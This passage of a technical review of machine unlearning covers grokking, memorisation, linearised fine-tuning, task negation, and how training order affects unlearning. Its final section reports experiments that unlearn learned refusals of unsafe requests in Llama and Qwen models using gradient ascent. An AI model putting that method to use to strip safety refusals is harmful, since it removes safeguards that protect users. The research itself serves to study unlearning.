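The experiments on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, provide a fairer test. The earlier network already fitted its retained training images perfectly and had a test accuracy of 90%, close to the grokked network's 93%. Liang and Li also included a spline-based network, which divides its inputs into regions and applies a linear rule within each. It was as accurate as the grokked network but had not grokked. They then used gradient ascent to remove 15% of the images in the chosen classes:

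| Network | Gradient similarity, forget and retain sets | Test accuracy afterwards | Forget accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 0.999 | 24.8% | 11.8% |
| Spline-based | 0.815 | 14.5% | 15.9% |
| Grokked | 0.426 | 48.3% | 6.4% |
| Retrained without the forget set | – | 84.6% | 84.0% |

The grokked network kept far more of its test accuracy than the spline-based one, so starting accuracy can't fully explain the results. This is the paper's best evidence that grokking itself helps. But gradient similarity doesn't explain the full ranking, because the spline-based network had lower gradient similarity than the pre-grokking one and still did worse on both measures.

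The retrained network shows that all three results are bad. It classified 84% of the forget images correctly without having trained on them, so a score of 6.4% is much further from the target than the original 100%. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, propose a score that takes this into account:

(1 − Δ_forget)(1 − Δ_retain)(1 − Δ_test)

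Each Δ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained networks, so a perfect match scores 1. For Liang and Li's SVHN results, this formula gives 0.09 for the grokked network and 0.05 for the earlier one. The grokked network would score 0.67 if it were left alone. It still scores higher than the earlier network after unlearning, but both attempts at unlearning failed.

Some of the benefit may come from flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Liang and Li tested this with SAM, an optimiser designed to find flat solutions. After gradient ascent, the SAM network's accuracy on retained and test images was between 41% and 47%, close to the grokked network's 48%. With the combined ascent and descent method, however, SAM did no better on these images than ordinary early-stopped training.

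The advantage was also smaller when the forget images came from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. In that case, gradient ascent left forget accuracy at 61.4% for the grokked network and 63.0% for the earlier one. This suggests that grokking may separate classes from one another better than it separates individual images within a class.

### What the gradient measurements show

Liang and Li explain the drop in gradient similarity with a simple model of a modular network. In this model, each example uses each module with probability p, and two examples that use the same module have gradients with similarity ρ within that module. The expected gradient similarity between two examples is then pρ. Assuming ρ is 0.9, they infer that each example in a grokked network uses about half of the modules.

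This formula works for two individual examples, but they also apply it to the average gradients of whole sets, where it fails because averaging cancels most of the differences between examples. With p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, their assumptions give a similarity of 0.45 between two examples, but about 0.99 between the averages of two sets of 100 examples. Two large sets would have a similarity of 0.43 only if they used systematically different modules. That is plausible here, since more than four fifths of the retained CIFAR-10 images came from the eight classes that were not in the forget set. But this would separate the classes, and retained images from the forget set's two classes could still overlap heavily with the forget images.

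The value of 0.999 before grokking may also have a simpler explanation on CIFAR-10. That network was still getting many training images wrong, so the same general improvements to its features may have helped on both sets. The measurements also need checking, because Liang and Li give the same pair of values, 0.999 and 0.426, for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so one pair may be mislabelled. Their appendix also reports that fine-tuning the earlier SVHN network on retained training images raised its test accuracy from about 90% to 99%, which is hard to believe.

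Grokking doesn't always reorganise a network. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that answer questions by combining two facts. Grokked and non-grokked versions used identical internal paths for questions like those they were trained on. Better generalisation alone is therefore not evidence that a network has separated its knowledge into modules.

### Examples that a language model learns early

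Liang and Li's language model experiment avoids some of these problems by comparing examples within a single model. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which has about 1.3 billion parameters, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. The model as a whole didn't grok, so they looked for "local grokking" in individual examples. An example counted as locally grokked if its loss fell by less than 0.01 between the 20th pass through the data and the end of training, and as ungrokked if its loss fell by more than 0.5. They then removed 50 to 200 examples of one kind or the other.

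Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model reproduces when prompted. With 50 examples, gradient ascent reduced it from 0.597 to 0.344 for the locally grokked group and to 0.518 for the ungrokked group. On the retained examples, it fell from 0.649 to 0.605 after unlearning the locally grokked group and to 0.556 after unlearning the ungrokked group. All six unlearning methods removed the locally grokked examples more thoroughly, although the difference was small for one method.

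This experiment holds the model and its training constant, but its definition of local grokking has little to do with grokking, which is late generalisation. The definition covers training examples that the model learned early. A low training loss does not show that the model has generalised, because it may have memorised the answer quickly. Invented biographies may also contain few general rules to learn.

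The locally grokked examples may be easier to learn. Liang and Li reply that the answers in these examples were slightly longer on average (157 characters against 150) and that the two groups' final losses did not differ significantly. But length is a weak measure of difficulty, since a long answer made of stock phrases can be easier to learn than an unusual name. They also report exactly the same starting extraction strength for both groups, which looks like a single shared figure. If so, the groups may have started from different levels.

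Other work disagrees on whether easy examples are harder to unlearn. *LoReUn* (2025) finds that CIFAR-10 images with a low loss are harder to forget, and suggests the reason is that the network has learned them well. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) instead expect that highly memorised examples, which networks usually learn late, may need more unlearning steps. Liang and Li's result fits this second view, since their ungrokked examples were also learned late. It doesn't directly contradict *LoReUn*, because their two groups of examples ended training with similar losses.

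### Why memorised examples might be easier to forget

Chang and Khanna approach the problem through curvature, which describes how sharply an example's loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum in each direction. They assume that the original network fits every training example so well that all the individual gradients are zero. Near that point, the gradient on example i is approximately Hᵢw, where Hᵢ is the example's curvature matrix and w is the displacement of the weights from the minimum. Each unlearning step then changes w to

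w − η[(1 − α)H_r w − αH_f w]

Here H_r and H_f are averages over small random batches from the retain and forget sets, and α is the importance given to forgetting. If w shrinks to zero, the network has returned to its original solution and unlearning has failed. If w grows without limit, the network has left that solution, which Chang and Khanna count as success.

Whether training leaves a solution depends partly on coherence, the degree to which different examples have their strongest curvature in the same directions. Suppose there is no forget set, the learning rate is 0.8, and each step uses one of two examples at random. If both examples have a curvature of 2 in the same direction, every step multiplies the displacement from the solution by 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so its size shrinks.

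Now suppose each example has a curvature of 4 in its own direction and none in the other's. The average curvature in each direction is still 2, but each step multiplies the displacement in a given direction by either −2.2 or 1, with equal probability. The squared displacement therefore grows by a factor of about 2.9 per step on average. Low coherence makes the batches differ, and this variation can drive the network away from its minimum.

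Chang and Khanna prove that the network will leave the minimum if

λ ≥ √2 σ / (η[(1 − α)n_f √(n_r/B − 1) + αn_r √(n_f/B − 1)])

where λ is the strongest curvature in a weighted average of the two sets, σ is the coherence across pairs of retain and forget examples, n_r and n_f are the sizes of the sets, and B is the batch size. For example, take 50 examples in each set, with α = 0.1, η = 1 and λ = 2. If B = 5, the theorem guarantees escape when σ is below about 212. If B = 25, it does so only below about 71, because larger batches vary less. If all the examples had the same single direction of curvature, σ would be 2,500.

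In simulations with curvature matrices that Chang and Khanna constructed by hand, the boundary between returning and escaping was close to the predicted one. This is good evidence for the mathematics near a minimum, but it doesn't show that escape is a good definition of unlearning, because escape can destroy knowledge that should be kept just as easily as unwanted knowledge. In the two-example illustration, the network left its solution even though there was nothing to forget.

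### Signal, noise and memorisation

To connect coherence with memorisation, Chang and Khanna analyse a two-layer network whose inputs each have two halves. One half contains a signal shared by every example, with its sign set by the correct label. The other contains random noise unique to that example. The signal-to-noise ratio is

‖μ‖ / (s√d)

where ‖μ‖ is the strength of the signal, s is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of noise values. If the ratio is high, the network can learn the shared signal. If it is low, the network has to fit the labels by memorising the noise. Random noise vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the memorised examples should have curvature in different directions, and therefore low coherence.

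The intuition is reasonable, but the theorem supports it only weakly. Chang and Khanna derive upper bounds on the two quantities whose ratio defines coherence, then divide one bound by the other. This doesn't bound the ratio, because the true values could be far below their bounds by different amounts. Even if one accepts the comparison, the results for very strong and very weak signals differ by at most a factor of two.

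In more direct experiments, Chang and Khanna trained small convolutional networks on 50 examples, varying the signal strength and the number of dimensions. They then ran 90 steps of unlearning on half of the examples. The networks with low training loss but high test error, which indicates memorisation, also had the highest loss on the forget set afterwards.

They saw a similar trend when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy, and the forget set was a tenth of the training images. The loss on the forget set, with its spread across runs, rose as follows:

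| Unlearning steps | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 0.3 | Noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.18 ± 0.21 | 0.17 ± 0.15 | 1.14 ± 0.61 |
| 450 | 2.50 ± 2.35 | 2.93 ± 1.29 | 5.58 ± 1.84 |

The network trained on the noisiest images forgot fastest, but the results for the two lower noise levels barely differed. A classifier that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3, so by the end the noisiest network was confidently wrong about many of the forget images. Neither experiment reports the loss on the retain set or compares the result with a retrained network, so they show that memorised answers are easier to disrupt, but not that they can be removed cleanly.

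*Confess What You Know* (2026) provides some evidence about collateral damage in language models, using forget requests that mix facts the model has memorised with facts it has never seen. Gradients on the memorised facts overlapped little with the retain gradient, while gradients on the unseen facts overlapped much more and caused most of the damage. This fits Chang and Khanna's claim that memorised items have low overlap, although the paper compares them with material the model never learned rather than material it learned by generalising.

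### Disrupting an answer and matching a retrained network

Zhao and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that unlearning is harder when the network has memorised the forget examples more. They give each training image a memorisation score, the probability that a network classifies it correctly when trained on it minus the probability when trained without it. An image that networks classify correctly 100% of the time when trained on it and 30% of the time when trained without it scores 0.7. They test forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores.

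Most methods came closest to the retrained network on images with low memorisation scores. This follows largely from how the score is defined. A network retrained without these images would usually still classify them correctly, so even leaving the original network unchanged works well. The original and retrained networks behave very differently on highly memorised images, so an unlearning method has more to change.

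The results for accuracy on the forget set are much closer to Chang and Khanna's. Several methods substantially reduced accuracy on highly memorised images, but it usually stayed high on images with low memorisation scores, because the network could still infer the correct labels from the rest of its training. Memorised answers are therefore easier to disrupt than generalised ones, which often don't need to be disrupted. Zhao and colleagues call it "overforgetting" when a method pushes accuracy below that of the retrained network.

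Methods that assign new labels to the forget images did better on highly memorised images than on images with low memorisation scores, the reverse of the usual trend. This is because they reduce forget accuracy aggressively, which helps when the retrained network would also get the images wrong and hurts when it would get them right. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues had the most success when they left the least memorised images alone, fine-tuned on the retain set for the middle group, and relabelled the most memorised images. This scored 0.965 on their measure, compared with 0.849 for fine-tuning alone.

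They also tested overlap separately from memorisation. Their entanglement score compares the spread of the forget and retain sets in the network's last hidden layer with the distance between their centres. Every method they tested did worse when entanglement was high, relabelling most of all. But the low, medium and high memorisation groups all had fairly high entanglement, so selecting unusual images did not produce a forget set that was well separated in the hidden layer. This counts against the idea that memorised examples are always isolated. However, two images can be close in hidden features and far apart in curvature, or the reverse.

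### Whether the two results conflict

On CIFAR-10, Liang and Li's result is compatible with Chang and Khanna's. The grokked network had the larger gap between training and test accuracy, so both papers imply that it should forget more easily. SVHN is a better test of the disagreement, because the gap shrank from about 10 points before grokking to 7 points afterwards. The grokked network still kept more of its accuracy and forgot more, which counts slightly against Chang and Khanna's account. But neither experiment measured coherence, and the gap on SVHN changed by only about three points.

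The papers also vary different things. Liang and Li train on the same images for longer, while Chang and Khanna change the images so that the network has more noise to memorise. A network that can't find a shared signal because of noise is different from one that hasn't trained long enough to find it. Training time and noise could both reduce overlap, but in different ways.

Generalisation may make it easier to remove a whole class of examples, and memorisation may make it easier to remove a single one. A network that has learned separate features for cats and lorries may be able to lose one class without much damage to the other. But all photographs of cats would rely on the same feature, so making the network fail on one would affect the rest. A memorised photograph with the wrong label relies on details that other photographs lack, and a small change might remove that answer alone. Two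 results are consistent with this explanation: Liang and Li's advantage was smaller with forget images from all ten classes, and Doshi and colleagues found one group of neurons for modular addition and another for wrong answers. Nobody has tested the explanation by removing both kinds of material from the same networks at several stages of training.

This would also change the second link in the conjecture, because low overlap doesn't require localised storage. Two random directions in a space of a million weights typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.001, even though both involve every weight. A memorised example could therefore be spread across many weights and still be easy to remove by further training, as long as the method follows that example's direction.

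Neither paper measures whether training was lazy or rich. Liang and Li cite the account of grokking as a lazy-to-rich transition but don't track the kernel. Chang and Khanna treat every network as approximately linear near its minimum, however it was trained, so in their theory the regime of the unlearning run is the one that matters.

Neither paper tests whether the forgotten examples return. Liang and Li's preprint and its appendices contain no relearning attack, and the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* doesn't mention one. Liang and Li test whether an attacker can tell that the forget images were in the training set, and grokked networks did somewhat better, but this test involves no further training. Chang and Khanna's networks might return to their original solution once the ascent on the forget set stops. Memorised examples could be the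 easiest to disrupt and still come back, as unusual images did in Siddiqui and colleagues' relearning attacks.

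## Fine-tuning that is kept linear

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so it can easily push a network well past where retraining would have left it. If a model is linear in its weights, its owner can avoid this by calculating the retrained model directly, without finding out where the unwanted behaviour is stored. Behaviours learned through lazy learning may therefore be easier to remove, even though each is spread over nearly all the weights.

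### Calculating the retrained model

Suppose someone fine-tunes the linear approximation of a pretrained network, using squared error and a penalty on how far the weights move. The result is a form of kernel regression, which Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, use to analyse fine-tuning. The finished model is

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

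Here f₀ is the pretrained model, X and y are the training examples and their targets, and λ is the strength of the penalty. K holds the neural tangent kernel's value for every pair of training examples, and k(x, X) holds its values between the input x and each training example. To delete some examples, the owner applies the same formula to the retain set:

f_r(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X_r)(K_r + λI)⁻¹(y_r − f₀(X_r))

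Both models add a weighted sum of kernel values to f₀, with one coefficient for each training example. Deleting examples removes their terms, but it also changes the other coefficients if the deleted examples overlap with the remaining ones.

Suppose there is one example to forget and one to keep. The pretrained model outputs zero on both, the penalty is negligible, and each example has a kernel value of 1 with itself. The kept example has a target of 1.

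| Overlap between the examples | Target of forgotten example | Coefficients before deletion (forgotten, kept) | Output on forgotten example after exact deletion | Output on kept example if one only drops the forgotten term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | −1 | −5, 5 | 0.8 | 5 |

After exact deletion, the kept example's coefficient is 1 in every row, and its output stays at 1. In the last row, the examples are similar but have opposite targets, so fitting both takes large opposing coefficients. Dropping only one of these coefficients leaves the other uncancelled.

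In the second row, exact deletion moves the weights by 0.44 times the kept example's gradient minus 0.56 times the forgotten example's gradient. This movement is perpendicular to the kept example's gradient, so the output on that example doesn't change. It could change every weight in the network, but calculating it requires the retained data, or at least their gradients.

After deletion, the model also has the same weights as one fine-tuned without the forgotten example, if training runs to its minimum (before then, even a linear model can depend on the order of its examples). Any relearning attack would therefore work equally well on both models, and the third and fourth links would hold automatically. But exact deletion removes only what the model learned in fine-tuning, so if the model had already learned the material in pretraining, that knowledge remains.

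### Models built for deletion

In *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) built an image classifier with two sets of weights. The first is trained in the ordinary way on "core" data that nobody will ask to delete. The second enters the model linearly and is trained on user data. Setting the second set to zero removes everything the model learned from user data at once.

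To delete only part of it, they change the user weights w to

w − H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on the retained data and H is its curvature matrix. With a single weight, the loss would be ½h(w − w_r)², where w_r is the retrained value. Its gradient is h(w − w_r), and dividing by the curvature h gives the exact distance to w_r, so one step is enough.

For a real network, H is too large to store. Golatkar and colleagues therefore approximate the step with a few passes through the data and add random noise to hide any traces the approximation leaves. More noise hides these traces better but reduces accuracy. They deleted 10% of the training images in ten separate requests, and each request took two or three passes, compared with 50 for retraining.

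The linear model was about as accurate as an ordinary fine-tuned network, but only after some changes. It needed different activation functions, because linearising a standard ResNet-50 gave results only slightly better than training a new final layer. For the aircraft and bird datasets, it also needed 30% of the task's own images added to the core data. An owner who might have to delete any of the task's images could not add them to the core data.

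Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023) take a simpler approach in *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*. They divide the training data into shards, fine-tune a separate linearised vision transformer on each, and average the weight changes. To delete an image, they subtract the contribution of the shard that contains it. No other shard's weights depend on that image, so this removes its influence completely.

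Dividing the data reduces accuracy, however. These are averages over seven image datasets, with only the last attention block fine-tuned:

| Number of shards | Linearised networks | Ordinary networks with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no division) | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 81.3% | 72.2% |
| 25 | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 75.7% | 62.2% |

The guarantee comes from dividing the data rather than from linearity, because subtracting a shard would be just as exact for the ordinary networks. Linearity makes averaging the weights equivalent to averaging the models' outputs, so the combined model works much better.

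Liu, Golatkar and Soatto found that dropping half of 50 shards reduced accuracy by a further 4.0%. But a few dozen deletion requests could affect most of the shards, even if each request concerned only one image. Retraining an affected shard on its remaining images keeps those images in use, and is still up to 50 times faster than retraining on the whole dataset.

Linear fine-tuning also works poorly on tasks far from the pretraining data, which is the usual limitation of lazy training. When seven attention blocks were fine-tuned, average accuracy was only 1.0 point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, but on a dataset of aircraft models it was 60.5% compared with 77.7%. Running the linearised model can take up to twice as much computation, though the increase is slight if only the last block is linear.

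### How quickly deleted classes return

Golatkar and colleagues tested relearning by fine-tuning the unlearned and retrained models on data that included the forget set, and counting how many steps each needed to learn the forget set. The two models needed a similar number of steps. A model unlearned with a rival method, which adds noise to an ordinary network's weights, did not match the retrained model on this measure.

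*Fast-NTK*, by Li, Hsu and colleagues, describes a related method that fine-tunes a small part of an ordinary pretrained network, between 0.05% and 4.88% of its parameters, and then treats that fine-tuning as if it had been linear. A single update moves these parameters to where the kernel formula predicts retraining would have left them. As in the two-example case, the update is perpendicular to the retained examples' gradients. Restricting the method to so few parameters makes it practical for a network with 88 million parameters and 5,000 images, whereas earlier versions could handle about 8 million parameters and 500 images.

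They removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and counted how many passes through the forget set each network needed to bring its training loss on that class below 0.05:

| Network and images per class | Retrained | Fast-NTK | Random labels | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2, 100 | 21.2 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 28.8 |
| MobileNet-V2, 500 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 77.2 |
| ResNet-110, 100 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 24.0 |
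| ViT-Small, 100 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 9.2 |

Fast-NTK came very close to the retrained network, as the theory predicts, but so did training on random labels, which has no such guarantee. The test therefore doesn't separate the two methods very well. They differ more clearly in accuracy on the retained classes. For MobileNet-V2 with 500 images per class, this was 80.8% for Fast-NTK and 66.9% for random labels, compared with 85.3% for the retrained network. Gradient ascent reduced it to 14.1%, so that network's slow relearning probably reflects general damage rather than thorough removal.

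This attack also differs from the one Siddiqui and colleagues used, because it trains on the whole forget set and measures the loss on those same images. It therefore doesn't test whether training on a few examples would restore performance on the rest. The retrained network also has some information about the forgotten class, because it starts from the same pretrained features. In a separate experiment on ImageNet-R, a linear classifier trained on the pretrained ViT-Small's features recognised between 66% and 80% of the images in the class to be forgotten. Li and colleagues warn that pretrained models may already contain information about the classes they are supposed to forget.

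### Subtracting a task

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task:

τ = θ* − θ₀

Adding the task vector τ to the pretrained weights θ₀ improves the model at the task. Task negation subtracts it instead, giving the weights θ₀ − ατ, where α controls the size of the step. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tests whether negation works better when fine-tuning is linear.

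They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and eight image classification tasks, such as recognising car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. For each task, they looked for the α that reduced accuracy the most while preserving at least 95% of the model's original accuracy on ImageNet, the control task. The table gives the average accuracy on the tasks they tried to remove, for three sizes of CLIP:

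| Method | ViT-B/32 (smallest) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then subtraction | 24.0% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary task vector, subtracted in the linearised model | 14.8% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Linear fine-tuning, then subtraction | 10.9% | 11.3% | 7.9% |

For the smallest model, linear fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the unwanted task by 13.1 points more than ordinary fine-tuning did, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (60.8% and 60.7%). Applying the ordinary task vector to the linearised model achieved 9.2 of those 13.1 points, so most of the gain didn't require linear training.

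In a linear model, adding τ and subtracting it change the output by equal and opposite amounts. If fine-tuning raised the score of the correct answer from 1 to 3, subtracting the full vector from the original weights would lower it from 1 to −1. In an ordinary network, the two changes need not be equal and opposite. The linearised model takes two to three times as long to run as the original and needs about twice as much memory to train.

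CLIP could already do these tasks before fine-tuning, and negation makes it worse at them than it was originally, so negation is quite different from deleting training data. The fine-tuning run only provides a direction along which to suppress an ability that the model acquired in pretraining. These results therefore show that a lazy removal run can work well, but not that abilities learned lazily are easier to remove.

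Linearised negation also offers little protection against someone who has the weights. The model calculates its output as

f(x; θ₀) − ατ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

and therefore has to keep a full copy of θ₀. An attacker could ignore the second term and recover the original model without any training. Deletion of fine-tuning data doesn't have this weakness, because the pretrained weights never depended on the deleted data.

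### Whether linearity is enough

Task arithmetic adds and subtracts behaviours by adding and subtracting weights. Roughly linear fine-tuning can explain at most part of why this works, because task arithmetic also uses the non-linear part of the network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues showed this by putting CLIP's ordinary task vectors into its linear approximation. Accuracy on the individual tasks fell substantially, so the fine-tuning had not been linear. Combining all eight task vectors gave an average accuracy of 71.4% in the smallest ordinary model, compared with 57.1% in its linear approximation.

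Linearity isn't sufficient either. When the experiment was repeated with randomly initialised networks, linear fine-tuning of the smallest one reached an average accuracy of 27.8% on the individual tasks, but adding the task vectors reduced this to 3.8%, which is no better than guessing.

"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" argues that task arithmetic requires weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. Linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for this property. Linearising CLIP strengthened disentanglement, but randomly initialised networks lacked it, so it must develop during pretraining.

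By the kernel formula, linear fine-tuning on traffic signs changes the output on a photograph of a car by a weighted sum of the kernel values between that photograph and the traffic signs. If those values are close to zero, one can add or subtract the traffic-sign vector with almost no effect on the outputs for cars. A fixed kernel does not guarantee small values, and the overlap in the earlier two-example case could have been 0.99, so removal can be exact and still change the outputs on other inputs.

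Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that CLIP's kernel separates tasks in this way, while the kernel of a randomly initialised network does so poorly. The most removable behaviours may therefore come from rich pretraining that separates tasks, followed by lazy fine-tuning that preserves the separation. Graldi and colleagues found that a similar sequence kept catastrophic forgetting low. But the CLIP experiments compare pretraining with no pretraining, so they don't show how rich the pretraining needs to be.

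### Enforcing disentanglement

Two papers from 2026 try to produce disentanglement deliberately. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, add a penalty to linear fine-tuning. In a linear model, adding a new task vector τ changes the outputs on another task's inputs by an average squared amount proportional to

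τᵀGτ

where G summarises how sensitive those outputs are to each direction in the weights. Suppose the other task has a sensitivity of 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A step of length 1 costs 4 along the first and 0.01 along the second, so training will favour the second if both help with the new task. G is much too large to store for a real network, but a compressed version works well and takes only a few minutes to calculate. Once someone has calculated it, training no longer needs the other task's data.

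In their negation experiments on the smallest CLIP model, average accuracy on the unwanted tasks fell to 3.4% with the penalty, compared with 9.3% for linear fine-tuning without it and 20.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher, at 62.4% instead of 60.5%. But 3.4% may be too low, because randomly initialised networks averaged about 5% on the same eight tasks in experiments by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. A model that does worse than guessing may still recognise the right answers and avoid them, which is suppression rather than removal.

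Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, connect disentanglement to localised storage. They prove that, under the linear approximation, disentanglement follows if different tasks depend on separate sets of internal features. Real tasks often share features, as they acknowledge, so they instead penalise overlap between the columns of each layer's weight change, which tends to make the vectors for different tasks closer to perpendicular.

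The penalty helped ordinary fine-tuning much more than linear fine-tuning. On the smallest CLIP model, adding it lowered accuracy on the unwanted tasks from 25.1% to 18.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 11.5% to 11.4% with linear fine-tuning. Linear fine-tuning without the penalty did considerably better than ordinary fine-tuning with it. Liu, Yin and colleagues also show that the columns of CLIP's pretrained weights are nearly perpendicular. They treat this as a sign of specialised features, but it is weak evidence because random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

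These two papers report language model results only for combining tasks. Porrello and colleagues combined six language tasks in T5-base, a small text model, and reached an average accuracy of 78.7% with their penalty, 76.9% with linear fine-tuning alone and 75.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. The differences are in the same direction as for images but much smaller. None of the main experiments on task vectors, from 2023 or 2026, or on tangent transformers includes a relearning attack.

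### Whether ordinary fine-tuning is already lazy

Exact deletion would be much more useful if ordinary fine-tuning of language models were close to linear, because nobody would have to build special models for it. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and found that fine-tuning often behaves like kernel regression when the task is presented as filling in a missing word. To classify a film review, for example, the model might complete "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". The model already learned to fill in missing words during pretraining, so fine-tuning may need to change it very little.

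However, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues point out that some of those results were not linear. CLIP's fine-tuning wasn't linear either, although it came closer in larger versions. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that larger versions come closer because each weight has to change less when there are more weights. If the same is true of language models, fine-tuning may be most nearly linear in the largest ones.

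Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore impose linearity instead of assuming it, by penalising the squared distance from the pretrained weights. With a penalty of strength λ, they prove that after training time t the weights have moved by at most a constant times

(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

Without the penalty, the limit is the same constant times t. With λ = 0.1 and t = 100, the penalty reduces the limit from 100 to 10 times the constant, and further training hardly increases it. However, the limit on the gap between the real model's outputs and those of its linear approximation keeps growing with training time, so it guarantees little after a long run. A very strong penalty also makes the model worse at the new task.

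*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning, but its direction stays very stable, as measured by the cosine similarity between the kernel's values before and during training. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing features instead of building new ones.

A stable direction helps predict which examples will interfere with each other, but it isn't enough for exact deletion. If every gradient doubled during fine-tuning, every kernel value would quadruple and the cosine similarity would still be 1. A deletion step calculated from the original gradients would then change the outputs by about twice the intended amount.

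## How the order and wording of training affect unlearning in language models

Exact deletion needs the retained data, but many unlearning methods for language models use only gradients from the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) call such methods local in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They show that the results of local unlearning depend on the order in which a model learned its data, even if the model is linear.

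### Two orders of training in a linear model

Yu and colleagues study linear regression trained in two stages. Each stage fits one dataset, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to their values at the end of the previous stage.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is also its output. Dataset A contains one example with target 1, and dataset B contains one with target 0. If θ starts at zero and the penalty is as strong as the loss, each stage moves θ halfway to its target. Training on A and then B takes θ to 0.5 and then 0.25, while training on B and then A leaves it at 0 and then takes it to 0.5.

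The owner now tries to remove A by gradient ascent. With a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies the distance between θ and A's target by 1.1. A model trained only on B would have θ = 0.

| Unlearning steps | θ after learning A, then B | θ after learning B, then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 | −0.46 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 50 | −87 | −58 | 29 |

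The first model reaches the retrained value after three steps, and the second after about seven. An owner who doesn't know the training order can't tell when to stop unlearning. The model that learned A last also forgets it more slowly, because it starts closer to A's target, where the loss is less steep.

In the general case, let Δθ₀ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning. After t steps of gradient ascent, the difference is

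Δθₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δθ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

Here X contains the k forget examples and η is the step size. Differences along directions that the forget examples use grow with every step, and all other differences stay the same. Yu and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions on m test examples is at least

(σ²‖PΔθ₀‖² / 4m)(1 + ρ)²ᵗ

PΔθ₀ is the part of the initial difference that lies along the forget examples' directions, σ measures how strongly the test examples depend on those directions, and ρ is a positive growth rate. If the data come from continuous distributions, PΔθ₀ is almost never zero. The predictions therefore diverge exponentially, and eventually at most one model can be close to the retrained one.

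The exponential growth of the gap between the two models reflects gradient ascent more than training order. Each model's error on the forget set also grows exponentially, so both models are probably useless by the time the gap is large. The practical problem appears much earlier, when the number of unlearning steps that suits one training history is wrong for the other. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use retained data, so it is compatible with exact deletion.

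This model is also fully lazy, because its output is linear in its weights. Two models can therefore learn the same data in the same regime and still respond differently to the same unlearning procedure, so the regime alone can't determine the outcome.

### Refusals learned early or late

To test this in language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets in sequence. Three datasets always came in the same order: general instructions, facts about invented authors, and school mathematics problems. The fourth, 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests, came first, second, third or last.

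They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO. Their forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 similar phrases after one pass through the forget set. These are the scores for gradient ascent:

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
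| Llama 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

If these are natural logarithms, a score of 0.18 means the probability of refusing fell by about 16%, while 5.34 means it fell by more than 99%. Unlearning used a lower learning rate for the two largest models, so their scores aren't comparable with the others. In Qwen 14B, the phrases became more likely on average when the model had learned refusals last, perhaps because probability moved from the exact wording in the forget set to its paraphrases.

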